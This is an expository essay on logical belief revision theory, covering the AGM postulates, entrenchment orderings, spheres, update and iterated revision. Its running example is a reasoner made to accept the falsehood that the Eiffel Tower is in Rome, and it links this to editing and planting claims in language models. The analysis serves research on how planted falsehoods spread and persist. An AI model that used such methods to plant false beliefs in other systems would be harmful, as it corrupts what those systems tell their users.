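A reasoner that drops only the belief that the tower is in Paris still has all four laws. As the earlier example showed, these laws reverse all its other opinions about the tower's location, so it comes to believe that the tower is not in Paris, rather than merely ceasing to believe that it is.

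A reasoner that keeps "in Paris" but drops the one-city law and the Paris law still infers from "in Rome" that the tower is in Italy, and therefore not in France. It now believes the tower is in Paris but not in France, which contradicts the Paris law it dropped. If it drops the Rome law instead of the Paris law, "in Paris" still implies France, and France rules out Italy. Its beliefs about Paris, France and Italy stay the same, so the falsehood is perfectly isolated, but this requires dropping both the one-city law and the Rome law. If it drops the one-city and one-country laws, every remaining inference goes through, and it concludes that the tower is in both cities and both countries.

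The smallest of these changes depends on what one counts. Dropping "in Paris" removes one sentence from the list, while each alternative removes two. If one counts reversed opinions about the tower's location instead, the smallest change is to drop the one-city law and the Rome law, since that reverses only the opinion about Rome itself. Logic does not settle which count matters. A reasoner chooses between the subsets by how reluctant it is to give up each belief, and logic does not determine that ordering either.

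*From Doyle to AGM* (Almeida and Casals, 2026) describes a similar choice. Someone believes that John was born in Portugal, that Pedro was born in Massaguassú and that the two are compatriots, so she infers that Massaguassú is in Portugal. Then she learns that it is in Brazil. She may have been wrong about John, Pedro or their being compatriots, and she can't tell which from Massaguassú's location alone.

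A reasoner who gives up a general rule can sometimes keep part of it. In an example of Gärdenfors's, a database contains the sentences that all European swans are white, that the bird in a trap is a swan, that it comes from Sweden and that Sweden is part of Europe. The bird turns out to be black. The database could drop the rule about swans but keep a weaker one, that all European swans except the one in the trap are white. A reasoner who accepts that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome could likewise believe that everything in Rome is in Italy except the Eiffel Tower. It would still have its usual reason to think that the Colosseum is in Italy, so isolating the falsehood would do little damage. The exception would be arbitrary, but it would not make the reasoner's beliefs inconsistent.

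### Keeping one subset, some or all

A reasoner with no reason to prefer one subset of its beliefs over another can use partial meet revision. It finds the largest subsets that do not imply ¬p, selects the best of them, keeps only the sentences that all the selected subsets share, and adds p. Suppose the reasoner with the five sentences cannot decide whether to drop the Paris law or the Rome law. It drops both, and keeps "in Paris" and the one-country law because both subsets contain them. It then believes that the tower is in both cities but in at most one of the two countries, and has no view on which.

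For belief sets, the revisions a reasoner can construct in this way are exactly those that satisfy the first six postulates. If the selection follows a consistent order of preference, they are exactly those that satisfy all eight. This result is the main achievement of the 1985 theory because it connects abstract conditions on revision with a method for carrying it out.

At the recipe's two extremes, a reasoner selects a single subset (maxichoice) or all of them (full meet). Both give absurd results for belief sets, and for the same reason. In classical logic, "if R, then X" is true whenever R is false, so a reasoner that disbelieves R is committed to both "if the tower is in Rome, it will rain in Oslo tomorrow" and "if the tower is in Rome, it will not rain in Oslo tomorrow". Its belief set contains such a pair for every question it could ask.

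Any largest subset consistent with R contains exactly one sentence from each pair. The two sentences together imply that the tower is not in Rome, so the subset cannot contain both, and if it contained neither, one could be added without contradicting R. If the reasoner selects a single subset and adds R, it can infer tomorrow's weather in Oslo from R and whichever sentence about Oslo survived. The same happens with every other pair. A reasoner that had no view on most things therefore acquires an opinion on every question its language can express, a result Gärdenfors calls "discomforting".

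Selecting all the subsets leads to the opposite result. Some subsets contain "if the tower is in Rome, the Colosseum is not". These cannot also contain the belief that the Colosseum is in Rome, because the two together rule out R. So that belief is not in every subset, and the reasoner loses it. The same is true of any belief that does not follow from R alone, which leaves the reasoner with only R and its logical consequences. It no longer believes that the tower is in Italy, because that follows from R only with the further belief that Rome is in Italy.

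Yet full meet revision satisfies all eight postulates. *Machine Learning as Iterated Belief Change a la Darwiche and Pearl* (2025) describes it as discarding every belief the reasoner held before a conflict. Someone who accepted that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome could therefore lose unrelated beliefs, such as what her own name is, without breaking any rule of a theory meant to keep change minimal.

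Recovery, one of AGM theory's rules for contraction, looks stricter because it requires that giving up a sentence and then adding it back restores every original belief (K ⊆ (K ÷ p) + p). When the reasoner gives up the belief that the tower is not in Rome, it must therefore keep "the tower is in Rome or X" for every X that it believed. If it later decided that the tower was not in Rome, it could use these sentences to infer every X again. But in a revision it instead adds that the tower *is* in Rome. This makes each "or" sentence true whether or not X is true, so the reasoner can't use these sentences to infer X.

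The tower example shows how much freedom the postulates leave. There are 16 ways to make its four atomic sentences true or false, which logicians call possible worlds, and R is true in eight of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that a partial meet revision by a sentence that contradicts the old beliefs is equivalent to selecting one or more of the worlds where the new sentence is true, and believing whatever holds in all the selected worlds. There are 255 ways to select from eight worlds. Full meet selects all eight, and maxichoice selects only one. The four outcomes in the table above are four of the eight possible maxichoice results. In another, the tower is in Rome but not in Italy, Paris or France.

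*When is an Example a Counterexample?* (2013) calls the six basic postulates "much too permissive" by themselves and relies on Superexpansion and Subexpansion to restrict them. These two additional postulates make a reasoner's responses to different sentences fit together, but for revision by R alone they exclude none of the 255 results, because each result fits some overall ordering of the worlds.

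Freund and Lehmann proposed a ninth postulate, under which the result of a severe revision does not depend on the old beliefs at all. An architect in Lyon and a schoolchild in Osaka who both think the tower is not in Rome would hold the same beliefs about everything once they accepted that it is. Freund and Lehmann concede that people will probably dislike this postulate at first, and that it conflicts somewhat with keeping as much of the old beliefs as possible. But they prove that it is compatible with the original eight, so those eight cannot guarantee that a reasoner's new beliefs resemble its old ones. Rohit Parikh later proposed a different addition, which protects beliefs on unrelated subjects.

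### Does it matter how the beliefs are stored?

The list of five sentences gave better results than a belief set because it left out the trivial conditionals about the weather in Oslo. It is a belief base, a set of explicitly held sentences from which the reasoner derives its other beliefs. Sven Ove Hansson, one of the main developers of this approach, gives the example of someone who believes that Shakespeare wrote *Hamlet*. She is also committed to "either Shakespeare or Dickens wrote *Hamlet*", but only because she believes Shakespeare wrote it. If she gives up that belief, she has no reason to keep the either/or sentence.

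Suppose the reasoner adds "the Colosseum is in Rome" to its list. This sentence plays no part in the conflict over the tower, so all four of the largest subsets contain it, and it survives even if the reasoner keeps only what they share. Hansson's postulate of Relevance protects all such sentences, because it lets a reasoner contracting its base drop a sentence only if that sentence helps imply what the reasoner is trying to give up. None of the five original sentences is in all four subsets, so a reasoner that used full meet on its base would keep the Colosseum sentence but lose those five, including every law about the tower.

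Two reasoners with the same beliefs can respond differently to the same news if one infers a belief that the other holds independently. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Abe and Bob both believe that the Liberal Party will support a steel subsidy and that Ms Smith, a Liberal MP, will vote for it. Abe holds these as two separate beliefs. Bob infers the second from the first, because he believes that Ms Smith will vote for the subsidy if and only if the party supports it. When both learn that the party will not support the subsidy, Abe still expects her to vote for it, but Bob expects her not to.

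So far the reasoner has believed that the tower is in France only because it is in Paris. Suppose its base also lists "the tower is in France" separately, perhaps from a quiz about countries. Its belief set is the same as before, but its base now has six largest subsets consistent with Rome instead of four. One of them drops "in Paris" and the Rome law. The reasoner then believes that the tower is in Rome and still in France, but not in Paris or Italy. Without the separate entry, the tower could stay in France only if it also stayed in Paris. A fact stored separately can survive when the reasoner gives up the belief it came from, although here the reasoner must also give up a law to keep it.

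Bases can also distinguish between different contradictory states, which belief sets cannot. A belief set with a contradiction contains every sentence, so all such sets are identical, but a contradictory base can list both "in Rome" and "in Paris" with everything else unchanged. A reasoner with a base can therefore reverse the order of the Levi identity, adding the new sentence first and then restoring consistency, even if the base is contradictory in between.

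Anna believed for an afternoon that the Eiffel Tower was in Rome, but kept it on the list for her weekend in Paris. Her false belief was isolated only because she had not yet repaired the contradiction. Once her friend pointed it out, she restored consistency by dropping the new belief instead of the old ones. Logicians call this procedure semi-revision. Unlike AGM revision, it does not guarantee that the new belief will be kept.

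Someone might put off the repair for a long time, because finding it can take a lot of work. Five sentences have only 32 subsets to consider, but 50 have more than a quadrillion. Almeida and Casals report that exact AGM revision is infeasible for large applications because its worst-case difficulty grows too fast. Practical systems often have to approximate it.

Bases also have a drawback. The rule that everything in Rome is in Italy implies the same rule with an exception for the Eiffel Tower. A belief set contains this restricted rule, so the reasoner can keep it when giving up the unrestricted one. In a base the restricted rule is only derived, so it is lost with the unrestricted rule unless the reasoner has listed it separately. The precise repair that would isolate a falsehood with the least change is therefore easier to make in a belief set, although a belief set also allows much worse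 repairs.

### Was the tower always in Rome, or did it move?

AGM theory treats new information as correcting a mistake about a world that has stayed the same. But people also change their beliefs because the world has changed. Katsuno and Mendelzon (1992), in *On the difference between updating a knowledge base and revising it*, call the first kind of change revision and the second update, and argue that no single set of postulates suits both.

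Suppose someone knows that either a book or a magazine is on a table, but not both. In a case of revision, she learns that it was a book and concludes that there is no magazine. In a case of update, she learns that somebody has since put a book on the table. She should not then conclude that there is no magazine, because it may have been there all along. The new sentence, "there is a book on the table", is compatible with her prior beliefs in both cases, but in the second she gives up the belief that only one of the two is there, which violates Vacuity.

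The difference arises because update changes each possibility separately. *Selective Credibility-Limited Belief Update* (Aravanis and Koutras, 2026) describes the standard method. The reasoner takes each world that might have been the actual one, finds the most plausible way for it to change so that the new sentence becomes true, and collects the results. If there was only a book, adding a book changes nothing, but if there was only a magazine, there are now both. The reasoner cannot tell which case it is in, so it has no opinion about whether the magazine is there.

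In the tower example, updating and revision can agree about the present but disagree about the past. A reasoner that updates on "the tower is in Rome" and keeps its four laws concludes that the tower is now in Rome and Italy and no longer in Paris or France, which matches the revision that dropped only "in Paris". But the updating reasoner still believes that the tower used to be in Paris, so it still considers old postcards and histories of the tower's construction by the Seine accurate. A reasoner that revises and comes to think that the tower was always in Rome has to explain away those postcards and histories.

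A false story about a change therefore leaves more of the surrounding beliefs in place than a false correction does. If engineers shipped the tower to Rome in the 1950s, as Bruno's father said, then every earlier photograph of it in Paris can be genuine, and Bruno needs his replica only to explain the later ones. But the story also implies that someone took the tower apart and that a ship or a train carried several thousand tonnes of iron to Italy.

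Standard update requires the reasoner to accept the reported change from every starting world, even where the change is physically impossible. Aravanis and Koutras give the example of a robot told to move a cup to a table and fill it. If the cup is broken, the robot can move it but can't fill it. Their version of update lets the reasoner accept only a weaker claim that follows from the original one, and this weaker claim can differ from one starting world to another. A reasoner told that workers had moved the Eiffel Tower to Rome overnight and painted it green might accept only that they had painted it green.

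Whether planting a falsehood resembles revision or update depends partly on the falsehood's wording. Friedman and Halpern, in *Modeling Belief in Dynamic Systems Part II*, argue that what matters for revision is whether the sentences describing the world can change truth value, not whether the world itself changes. "The block is on the table" can be true now and false later, but "the block is on the table at time 0" cannot. They show that adding a time to every sentence turns standard update into something very close to AGM revision. "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome" has no date, so it leaves open whether the tower has always been there.

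Planting the false belief is closer to revision than to update, because the tower has not moved and a correct description of a fixed world is being replaced with an incorrect one. But the reasoner may treat it as an update. In Friedman and Halpern's analysis, a reasoner that updates explains each new observation by the most recent change that could account for it, so it would infer from the bare sentence that somebody had just moved the tower. Researchers often describe their edits to language models as belief revision, but Hase and colleagues point out that an edit such as "The Space Needle is in London" also comes with no source or context. Nothing in the edit indicates whether the Space Needle has moved to London or was never in Seattle.

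## How do entrenchment orderings decide what gives way?

A reasoner that accepts that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome cannot choose among the 255 possible results just by changing as little as possible. In *Two Dogmas of Belief Revision*, the philosopher Hans Rott proves that this advice can never settle such a choice. When a reasoner accepts a sentence it used to reject, any two different belief sets it might end up with each change the status of some sentence that the other leaves alone, so neither change is part of the other. To choose, the reasoner also has to know which of its beliefs it is more reluctant to give up. In 1988, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson described this reluctance with an ordering they called epistemic entrenchment.

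### The five postulates

The ordering compares sentences in pairs, where p ≤ q means that q is at least as entrenched as p, and p < q means that q is more entrenched. Gärdenfors stresses that the theory needs only the order, not numbers. The ordering must satisfy five postulates.

| Postulate | In symbols | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Transitivity | If p ≤ q and q ≤ r, then p ≤ r | Otherwise a reasoner might prefer to give up p before q, q before r and r before p |
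| Dominance | If p implies q, then p ≤ q | Giving up q means giving up p too, so giving up p alone is the smaller loss |
| Conjunctiveness | p ≤ p ∧ q, or q ≤ p ∧ q | To give up "p and q", a reasoner need only give up one of them |
| Minimality | If K is consistent, p is outside K exactly when p ≤ q for every q | A sentence the reasoner does not believe has no hold on it |
| Maximality | If q ≤ p for every q, then p is a logical truth | A reasoner can give up anything except logical truths |

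Dominance and Conjunctiveness together make a conjunction exactly as entrenched as its weaker part, so a conjunction of five equally entrenched claims is as entrenched as each claim alone. An entrenchment ordering therefore cannot capture how Bruno's story about the replica loses credence with each excuse he adds.

The first three postulates also imply that the reasoner can compare any two sentences, however unrelated. If it has beliefs about who wrote *Hamlet* and how tall the Eiffel Tower is, it must either be more willing to give up one than the other or hold the two equally firmly.

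### Why the rule looks at "p or q"

Gärdenfors and Makinson turned the ordering into a rule for contraction. Writing ∨ for "or", the rule is that a reasoner giving up p keeps a belief q only if

p < (p ∨ q), or p is a logical truth.

The second clause covers logical truths, which no reasoner can give up, so nothing changes. Gärdenfors calls the first clause "somewhat counterintuitive". It would seem more natural to keep q whenever q is more entrenched than p.

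An example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows the problem with that simpler rule. A scholar believes that her car is in front of the house and that Shakespeare wrote *The Tempest*. She should be able to give up either belief without losing the other. Under the simpler rule she can't, because giving up the more entrenched belief also removes the less entrenched one. If they are equally entrenched, giving up either removes both.

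The disjunction avoids this by testing whether q would still stand if p were false, since "p or q" is then true only if q is true. The scholar therefore asks whether she would find it harder to accept being wrong about both the car and Shakespeare than about the car alone. She surely would, so she keeps her belief about Shakespeare. In *Just Because*, Rott explains a similar case by noting that two separate basic beliefs support the disjunction, which can make it more secure than either of them.

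For revision, however, Rott proved that the simpler rule gives the same results. Suppose the scholar was surer that her car was in front of the house than that Shakespeare wrote *The Tempest*, and she then learns that the car is not there. The simpler rule removes her belief about Shakespeare but keeps the more entrenched sentence "the car is there or Shakespeare wrote *The Tempest*". When she adds that the car is not there, it follows again that Shakespeare wrote the play.

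Accepting a planted falsehood is a revision, so either rule can be used. To give up the belief "the tower is not in Rome", the reasoner checks the disjunction "the tower is not in Rome, or q" for each other belief q. In classical logic, this disjunction is equivalent to "if the tower is in Rome, then q".

### The tower with the laws on top

Suppose the reasoner ranks its four laws above the particular facts (the tower is in Paris and France, and not in Rome or Italy). It keeps "in Paris" only if it ranks "if the tower is in Rome, it is in Paris" as more entrenched than "not in Rome". The postulates rule out that ranking.

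1. The conditional and the one-city law together imply that the tower is not in Rome, since otherwise it would be in both cities.
2. By Dominance, "not in Rome" is at least as entrenched as the conditional and the law taken together.
3. That conjunction is exactly as entrenched as its weaker part.
4. The one-city law is more entrenched than "not in Rome", so the weaker part must be the conditional.
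5. The conditional is therefore no more entrenched than "not in Rome", and "in Paris" has to go.

The system gives up "in France" for a similar reason. If the tower were in Rome, the Rome law would put it in Italy, and the one-country law would then rule out France. So "if the tower is in Rome, it is in France" implies, with those two laws, that the tower is not in Rome. Both laws outrank "not in Rome", so the conditional must again be the premise that does not.

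The laws survive. Each law implies the disjunction "the tower is not in Rome, or this law holds", so Dominance places the disjunction at least as high as the law. Of the four consistent subsets in the earlier table, the ordering therefore selects the one that drops only "in Paris".

### What changes when a law ranks lower

Someone who remembers Vatican City, a separate state that Rome surrounds, might trust the Rome law less than the others. Suppose the reasoner lowers this law, "if the tower is in Rome, it is in Italy", to the level of the particular facts. The law still cannot rank below "the tower is not in Rome". Classical logic counts the law as true whenever the tower is not in Rome, so "the tower is not in Rome" implies the law, and Dominance ranks the law at least as high.

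The reasoner now loses the Rome law when it gives up "not in Rome", since the two are equally entrenched. It still gives up "in Paris" because the one-city law still outranks "not in Rome". But the argument that removed "in France" no longer holds, because it relied on the Rome law being more entrenched. The reasoner's belief about the country now depends on how it ranks the conditionals. If neither "if it is in Rome, it is in France" nor "if it is in Rome, it is not in Italy" outranks "not in Rome", it has no view on the country. If it holds "in France" more firmly than "not in Rome", it keeps "in France" and places the tower in Rome, France.

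A perfectly isolated falsehood would leave the tower in Paris and France but not Italy. To get this result, the reasoner must also demote the one-city law, but it can't demote that law alone because the other three imply it. If the tower were in both cities, the Paris and Rome laws would put it in both countries, which the remaining law forbids. The one-city law is therefore at least as entrenched as the weakest of the other three.

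| Ordering | Where the tower is once the reasoner accepts "in Rome" |
|---|---|
| All four laws above the particular facts | Rome and Italy, but not Paris or France |
| Rome law level with the particular facts | Rome but not Paris, with no view on the country |
| Rome law level with "not in Rome", and "in France" above both | Rome and France, but not Paris or Italy |
| One-city and Rome laws level with "not in Rome", and the other particular facts above them | Paris, Rome and France, but not Italy |

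Any ordering that isolates the falsehood has to rank "if the tower is in Rome, it is in Paris" above the law that nothing is in both cities. That conditional is a very strange thing to be sure of by itself. A reasoner could be committed to it only because it was so sure the tower is in Paris that it would give up the law before giving up that belief.

### The same ordering as a set of spheres

Gärdenfors and Makinson proved a representation theorem for this rule. If an ordering satisfies the five postulates, the contraction that the rule defines from it satisfies all eight AGM postulates for contraction, which correspond to the eight for revision. Conversely, any contraction that satisfies the eight can be defined by the rule from an ordering that satisfies the five. One can recover that ordering by looking at what happens when the reasoner gives up "p and q". If the reasoner loses p, then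 q is at least as entrenched as p.

Adam Grove described the same information in terms of possible worlds, also in 1988. The innermost sphere contains the worlds that fit everything the reasoner believes. Each successive sphere contains the previous one and adds worlds that are less like what the reasoner believes. To accept a new sentence, the reasoner finds the smallest sphere that contains a world where the sentence is true. It then believes whatever holds in all the worlds in that sphere where the sentence is true. A belief is more entrenched the farther out one must go to find a world where it is false.

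Five of the 16 worlds in the tower example obey all four laws. A reasoner that ranks the laws above the particular facts and makes no finer distinctions has three spheres.

| Sphere | Worlds it adds |
|---|---|
| Innermost | The tower is in Paris and France |
| Middle | It is in Rome and Italy; in France but neither city; in Italy but neither city; or in none of the four places |
| Outermost | The 11 worlds that break at least one law |

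The tower is in Rome in only one of the five worlds that obey the laws. That world determines the new beliefs, so the ordering reduces 255 possible results to one. Lowering the Rome law to the level of the particular facts adds two worlds to the middle sphere. The tower is in Rome in both, but it is also in France in one and in neither country in the other. The sphere then contains three worlds where the tower is in Rome, and the country differs between them, so the reasoner has no view on it.

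Grove proved that revision by spheres matches revision by entrenchment exactly. The spheres also clarify the disjunction in the contraction rule. A reasoner giving up p keeps q if the nearest world where p and q are both false is farther out than the nearest world where p is false.

### Where does an ordering come from?

The theorems show that a well-behaved reasoner acts as though it had an entrenchment ordering, but they do not supply one. Almeida and Casals consider this one of the obstacles to building working systems, because AGM theory gives limited guidance on how to obtain the ordering from users, data or experts.

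Gärdenfors suggested ranking beliefs by usefulness. A reasoner may be fully certain of two beliefs and still find one more valuable for planning or scientific inquiry. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy bases the ranking on explanatory power and overall informational value, and concludes that a reasoner should generally keep laws of nature over single facts. The ordering with the laws on top follows this advice.

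Entrenchment can instead be based on evidence. Friedman and Halpern treat an ordering of worlds or sentences as a judgement of plausibility made before the new information arrives, and show that revision then amounts to conditioning on that information, much as in probability theory. Ranking by plausibility can disagree sharply with ranking by usefulness. The tower's being in Paris explains almost nothing else, but millions of people have seen it there. The Rome law is more general, and Vatican City is a possible counterexample to it. A reasoner that ranked beliefs by evidence might well be surer that the tower is in Paris than that the law is true.

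Quine's preference for leaving the centre of the web alone resembles an entrenchment ordering with mathematics and logic at the top and the brick houses on Elm Street near the bottom, but Rott argues that the resemblance is only partial. Quine wanted the new system to fit experience, be simple, and disturb the old one as little as possible. Only the last criterion compares the new beliefs with the old, and it is the only one that belief revision theorists had tried to capture. The other two are qualities of the new system as a whole, which a ranking of old beliefs does not measure. A reasoner that exempts only the Eiffel Tower from the Rome law may lose very little, but its new system is less simple than the old one.

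Rott also doubts that the ordering explains why a reasoner changes its beliefs as it does. He compares it to revealed preferences in economics, which are inferred from a person's choices. If "more entrenched" just means "kept when one of two beliefs had to go", then citing entrenchment to explain why the reasoner kept a belief is circular. A useful prediction therefore requires an independent measure of entrenchment, such as asking the reasoner beforehand how sure it is of the belief or how much else depends on it.

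On Hansson's view of belief bases, merely derived beliefs, such as the belief that either Shakespeare or Dickens wrote *Hamlet*, deserve no standing of their own. This suggests a more basic objection to entrenchment orderings, which have to rank even these beliefs. According to Rott, Hansson also argues that local changes are possible only in a belief base, because a logically closed set is too large and too tightly connected.

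The ordering can still record some of what a base would. Abe and Bob held the same beliefs about Ms Smith's vote but reacted differently to the same news. Different rankings are enough to represent this, with Abe ranking "she will vote for the subsidy" above "she will vote for it if and only if her party supports it" and Bob ranking them the other way round.

### What a planted falsehood should cost

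Under the simpler rule, a reasoner that accepts a falsehood p keeps every belief more entrenched than "not p". It keeps any other belief q only if "if p, then q" is more entrenched than "not p". So the more firmly the reasoner held "not p", the more of its other beliefs it could lose.

Suppose the system also has a vague memory that the tower is brown, which it holds less firmly than the facts about location. It might accept any of three falsehoods.

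- That the tower is not brown contradicts only the vague memory. The reasoner gives that up, and everything about the tower's location stays the same.
- That the tower is in Rome contradicts better entrenched facts. With the laws on top, it reverses the reasoner's opinions about both cities and both countries.
- That the tower is in both Paris and Rome contradicts the one-city law. If all four laws are equally entrenched and the reasoner draws no distinctions among the worlds that break them, it loses every law, along with its opinions about the tower's country and colour. It believes only that the tower is in both cities, plus whatever follows from that by logic.

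Rott shows that a reasoner can keep a belief and drop a more entrenched one, contrary to the slogan that the least entrenched beliefs go first. In the Rome case, the vague memory that the tower is brown can survive this way. The reasoner also believes "if the tower is brown, it is not in Rome", simply because it believes that the tower is not in Rome. This conditional is more entrenched than the memory, and the two together rule out Rome, so one of them has to go. The slogan implies that it should be the memory. But suppose the reasoner thinks a tower moved to Rome would be brown anyway, and ranks "if the tower is in Rome, it is brown" above "the tower is not in Rome". The contraction rule then keeps the memory and drops the more entrenched conditional. Rott blames the slogan rather than the rule, and the result is sensible, since the dropped conditional had no support once the tower was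 in Rome.

So whether unrelated beliefs survive depends on how the reasoner ranks conditionals it may never have considered. A common way to build an ordering is to start with a ranked list of basic beliefs and make every derived belief as strong as the weakest premise in its best derivation. Rott shows that this works badly with the contraction rule. The disjunction "the tower is not in Rome, or it is brown" would be only as strong as the stronger of its two parts, which is "not in Rome". It fails the test, and the vague memory is lost. Every other basic belief that ranks no higher than "not in Rome" is lost too, even one about Shakespeare. Logicians call this the drowning effect. Rott's alternative compares beliefs by how good a set of basic beliefs the reasoner could keep after giving each of them up. This works better, but it leaves some pairs of beliefs unranked, so it satisfies only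 a weaker version of the postulates.

A reasoner might also refuse a falsehood that would force wide changes in its beliefs. *Credibility Limited Revision* (Hansson, Ferme and colleagues, 2001) generalises both entrenchment and spheres to allow for this. In the sphere version, the reasoner accepts only claims that are true in some world inside a boundary. If the boundary encloses only the five worlds that obey the laws, the reasoner accepts that the tower is in Rome but rejects the claim that it is in both cities, which leaves its beliefs unchanged. A clash with the laws can therefore lead to very wide change or to none, depending on where the boundary lies.

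The best candidate for an isolated falsehood is one that contradicts only poorly entrenched beliefs. Whether a false location for the Eiffel Tower qualifies depends on what determines entrenchment. If explanatory power does, the reasoner gives up "in Paris" easily and revises only a few related facts. If evidence does, "in Paris" ranks above a great many of the reasoner's other beliefs, and the reasoner must either reject the false location or open all of those beliefs to revision. Experiments that plant plausible and implausible claims in language models provide evidence about which account is closer to what happens.

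## How long does an accepted falsehood last as evidence arrives?

A reasoner that has accepted that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome will later encounter contrary evidence, such as maps, photographs and travellers' reports. Whether it keeps the falsehood depends on how it revises its beliefs each time, and AGM theory covers only one revision. The theory uses an ordering of possible worlds to determine the new beliefs, but it doesn't supply the new ordering needed for the next revision. Wolfgang Spohn argues in *Ranks AGM Style* that belief revision theory "does not deserve its name" until it solves this problem.

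Suppose the reasoner ranked its laws above the particular facts, so it now believes the tower is in Rome and in Italy. If it then learns that the tower is not in Rome, it might return to believing the tower is in Paris, conclude that the tower is in neither city, or decide that the tower is in Paris but not in France. There are again 255 possible results, and AGM theory allows all of them.

### Four postulates for repeated revision

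*On the Logic of Iterated Belief Revision* (Darwiche and Pearl, 1997) added four postulates to restrict these results. The postulates apply to the reasoner's whole state, S, which includes its ordering of worlds as well as its beliefs. S ∗ p ∗ q is the state that results when a reasoner in state S accepts p and then q.

| Postulate | Condition | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| C1 | If q implies p, then S ∗ p ∗ q and S ∗ q contain the same beliefs | More specific news makes the earlier, vaguer news redundant |
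| C2 | If q implies ¬p, then S ∗ p ∗ q and S ∗ q contain the same beliefs | News that contradicts earlier news cancels it completely |
| C3 | If S ∗ q contains p, so does S ∗ p ∗ q | If q alone would lead the reasoner to believe p, it still does after the reasoner has accepted p |
| C4 | If S ∗ q does not contain ¬p, neither does S ∗ p ∗ q | Accepting p first never causes the reasoner to reject p later |

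A reasoner that accepts "in Rome" must keep the worlds where this is true in their old order among themselves, and do the same for the worlds where it is false. It may move the Rome worlds forward relative to the others, but never back. The postulates don't determine how far it moves them.

If a reasoner accepts the falsehood that the tower is in Rome and then learns that it is not, C2 requires it to end up with the same beliefs as if it had learned only the correction. It already believed the tower was not in Rome before accepting the falsehood, so all its original beliefs return, including that the tower is in Paris and in France. A falsehood that someone flatly retracts therefore does no lasting damage. Jin and Thielscher (2006), in *Iterated Belief Revision, Revised*, prove that full meet revision satisfies the other three postulates but not C2. A reasoner that uses full meet revision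 and discards its old beliefs to accept the falsehood does not get them back after the retraction.

*Iterated Belief Change, Computationally* (2022) counts all four postulates among the important principles that researchers now accept. However, *Iterated revision and the axiom of recovery* calls C2 controversial and traces it to the intuition behind AGM theory's disputed Recovery rule. In *Conflicts between Relevance-Sensitive and Iterated Belief Revision*, Peppas, Fotinopoulos and Seremetaki found that the postulates also conflict with Parikh's postulate, which isolates beliefs from revisions on unrelated subjects.

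### One map, two outcomes

Evidence against a falsehood is usually less direct than a retraction. Suppose the reasoner sees a trusted map that puts the tower in Paris. It learns what the map shows, which is different from learning where the tower is. The difference matters because, as Friedman and Halpern point out, standard revision treats an observation as carrying no information except that its content should be believed. Most observations carry more information than that. For example, someone trekking in Nepal who observes that it is raining in Boston may also learn that Nepal has cable television.

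If we leave out worlds that break the laws and assume the tower is in Paris or Rome, four worlds remain. The reasoner trusts the map, so it first ranks the worlds where the map is accurate above those where it is wrong. The computer scientist Craig Boutilier proposed a rule called natural revision, which moves only the most plausible Rome world to the top. Abhaya Nayak's lexicographic revision moves every Rome world above every Paris world.

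| Plausibility | Before accepting Rome | After natural revision | After lexicographic revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest | In Paris, map shows Paris | In Rome, map shows Rome | In Rome, map shows Rome |
| Second | In Rome, map shows Rome | In Paris, map shows Paris | In Rome, map shows Paris |
| Third | In Paris, map shows Rome | In Paris, map shows Rome | In Paris, map shows Paris |
| Lowest | In Rome, map shows Paris | In Rome, map shows Paris | In Paris, map shows Rome |

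When the reasoner sees that the map shows the tower in Paris, it believes it is in the highest-ranked remaining world where the map shows this. After natural revision, the tower is in Paris in that world, so the reasoner drops the falsehood. But after lexicographic revision, the tower is in Rome in that world, so the reasoner keeps the falsehood and concludes that the map is wrong.

Both reasoners held the same beliefs before they saw the map. They differed in their conditional beliefs, meaning what they would believe if they learned something new. Natural revision changes as few of these as possible, so the falsehood changed where the reasoner that revised this way thought the tower was, but not what it would conclude from a map showing Paris. Lexicographic revision reversed what the other reasoner would conclude from that map.

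If a guidebook, a railway timetable or a friend's photograph suggests that the tower is in Paris, the lexicographic reasoner decides that the source is wrong. It keeps believing that the tower is in Rome as long as the evidence is logically compatible with that. If it has to accept outright that the tower is in Paris, it gives up the law that nothing is in both cities, so that it can still believe the tower is in Rome. The falsehood is extremely stable, but keeping it means distrusting every source that disagrees.

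Natural revision has a different drawback, which is that it can make the reasoner give up unrelated beliefs. Suppose the reasoner learns, after accepting that the tower is in Rome but before seeing the map, that the tower's lifts are closed. When the map contradicts its beliefs, natural revision makes it give up the belief about the lifts as well. *Admissible and Restrained Revision* (Booth and Meyer, 2011) discusses an example from Darwiche and Pearl that shows the same problem. Someone takes a strange animal for a bird, sees as it approaches that it is red, and then learns from an expert that it is not a bird. Natural revision makes her give up the belief that it is red.

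Lexicographic revision can give too much weight to recent information. In another of Booth and Meyer's examples, a visitor to a wildlife park sees a distant red creature, and a local tells her that if it is red, it is a bird. The creature comes closer and is clearly not a bird. Under lexicographic revision, she keeps the local's rule and concludes that the creature is not red, although she saw its colour herself. Even so, Camargo compares six ways of reordering worlds and prefers one that, like Nayak's, puts every world where the new sentence is true ahead of every world where it is false.

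Booth and Meyer propose a compromise called restrained revision, which moves the most plausible Rome worlds to the top and otherwise favours Rome only to break ties. With this rule, the reasoner drops Rome when it sees the map but still believes that the lifts are closed. The rule isn't always convincing either. Suppose a detective believes that exactly one of John and Mary committed a murder, then gets persuasive evidence first against John and later against Mary. Under restrained revision, the detective concludes that John is innocent. Darwiche and Pearl thought the detective should conclude that both were involved.

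### How many reports does it take?

All these rules use only the order of the worlds, so they can't represent how strongly the reasoner accepted the falsehood or how much a map should count against it. Spohn (2009), in *A Survey of Ranking Theory*, represents both with numbers. A ranking function gives each world a degree of disbelief, usually a whole number, with 0 for the worlds the reasoner does not disbelieve at all. A sentence has the rank of the lowest-ranked world where it is true. Writing κ for rank, the firmness of a belief in p is

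κ(¬p) − κ(p).

The reasoner believes p if the firmness of p is positive, disbelieves p if it is negative, and has no view if it is 0. A report of strength x in favour of p raises the firmness by x, and a report of strength x against p lowers it by x.

Suppose the reasoner believes with firmness 5 that the tower is in Rome. It then sees three independently made maps that all show the tower in Paris, and it assigns a rank of 2 to the possibility that any given map is wrong. To keep its belief, it has to suppose that every map so far is wrong, which adds 2 per map and comes to 6 after the third, whereas accepting Paris only requires overcoming the original 5.

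| Maps seen | Rank of Rome, with every map wrong | Rank of Paris, with every map right | Firmness of Rome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 1 | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| 2 | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| 3 | 6 | 5 | −1 |

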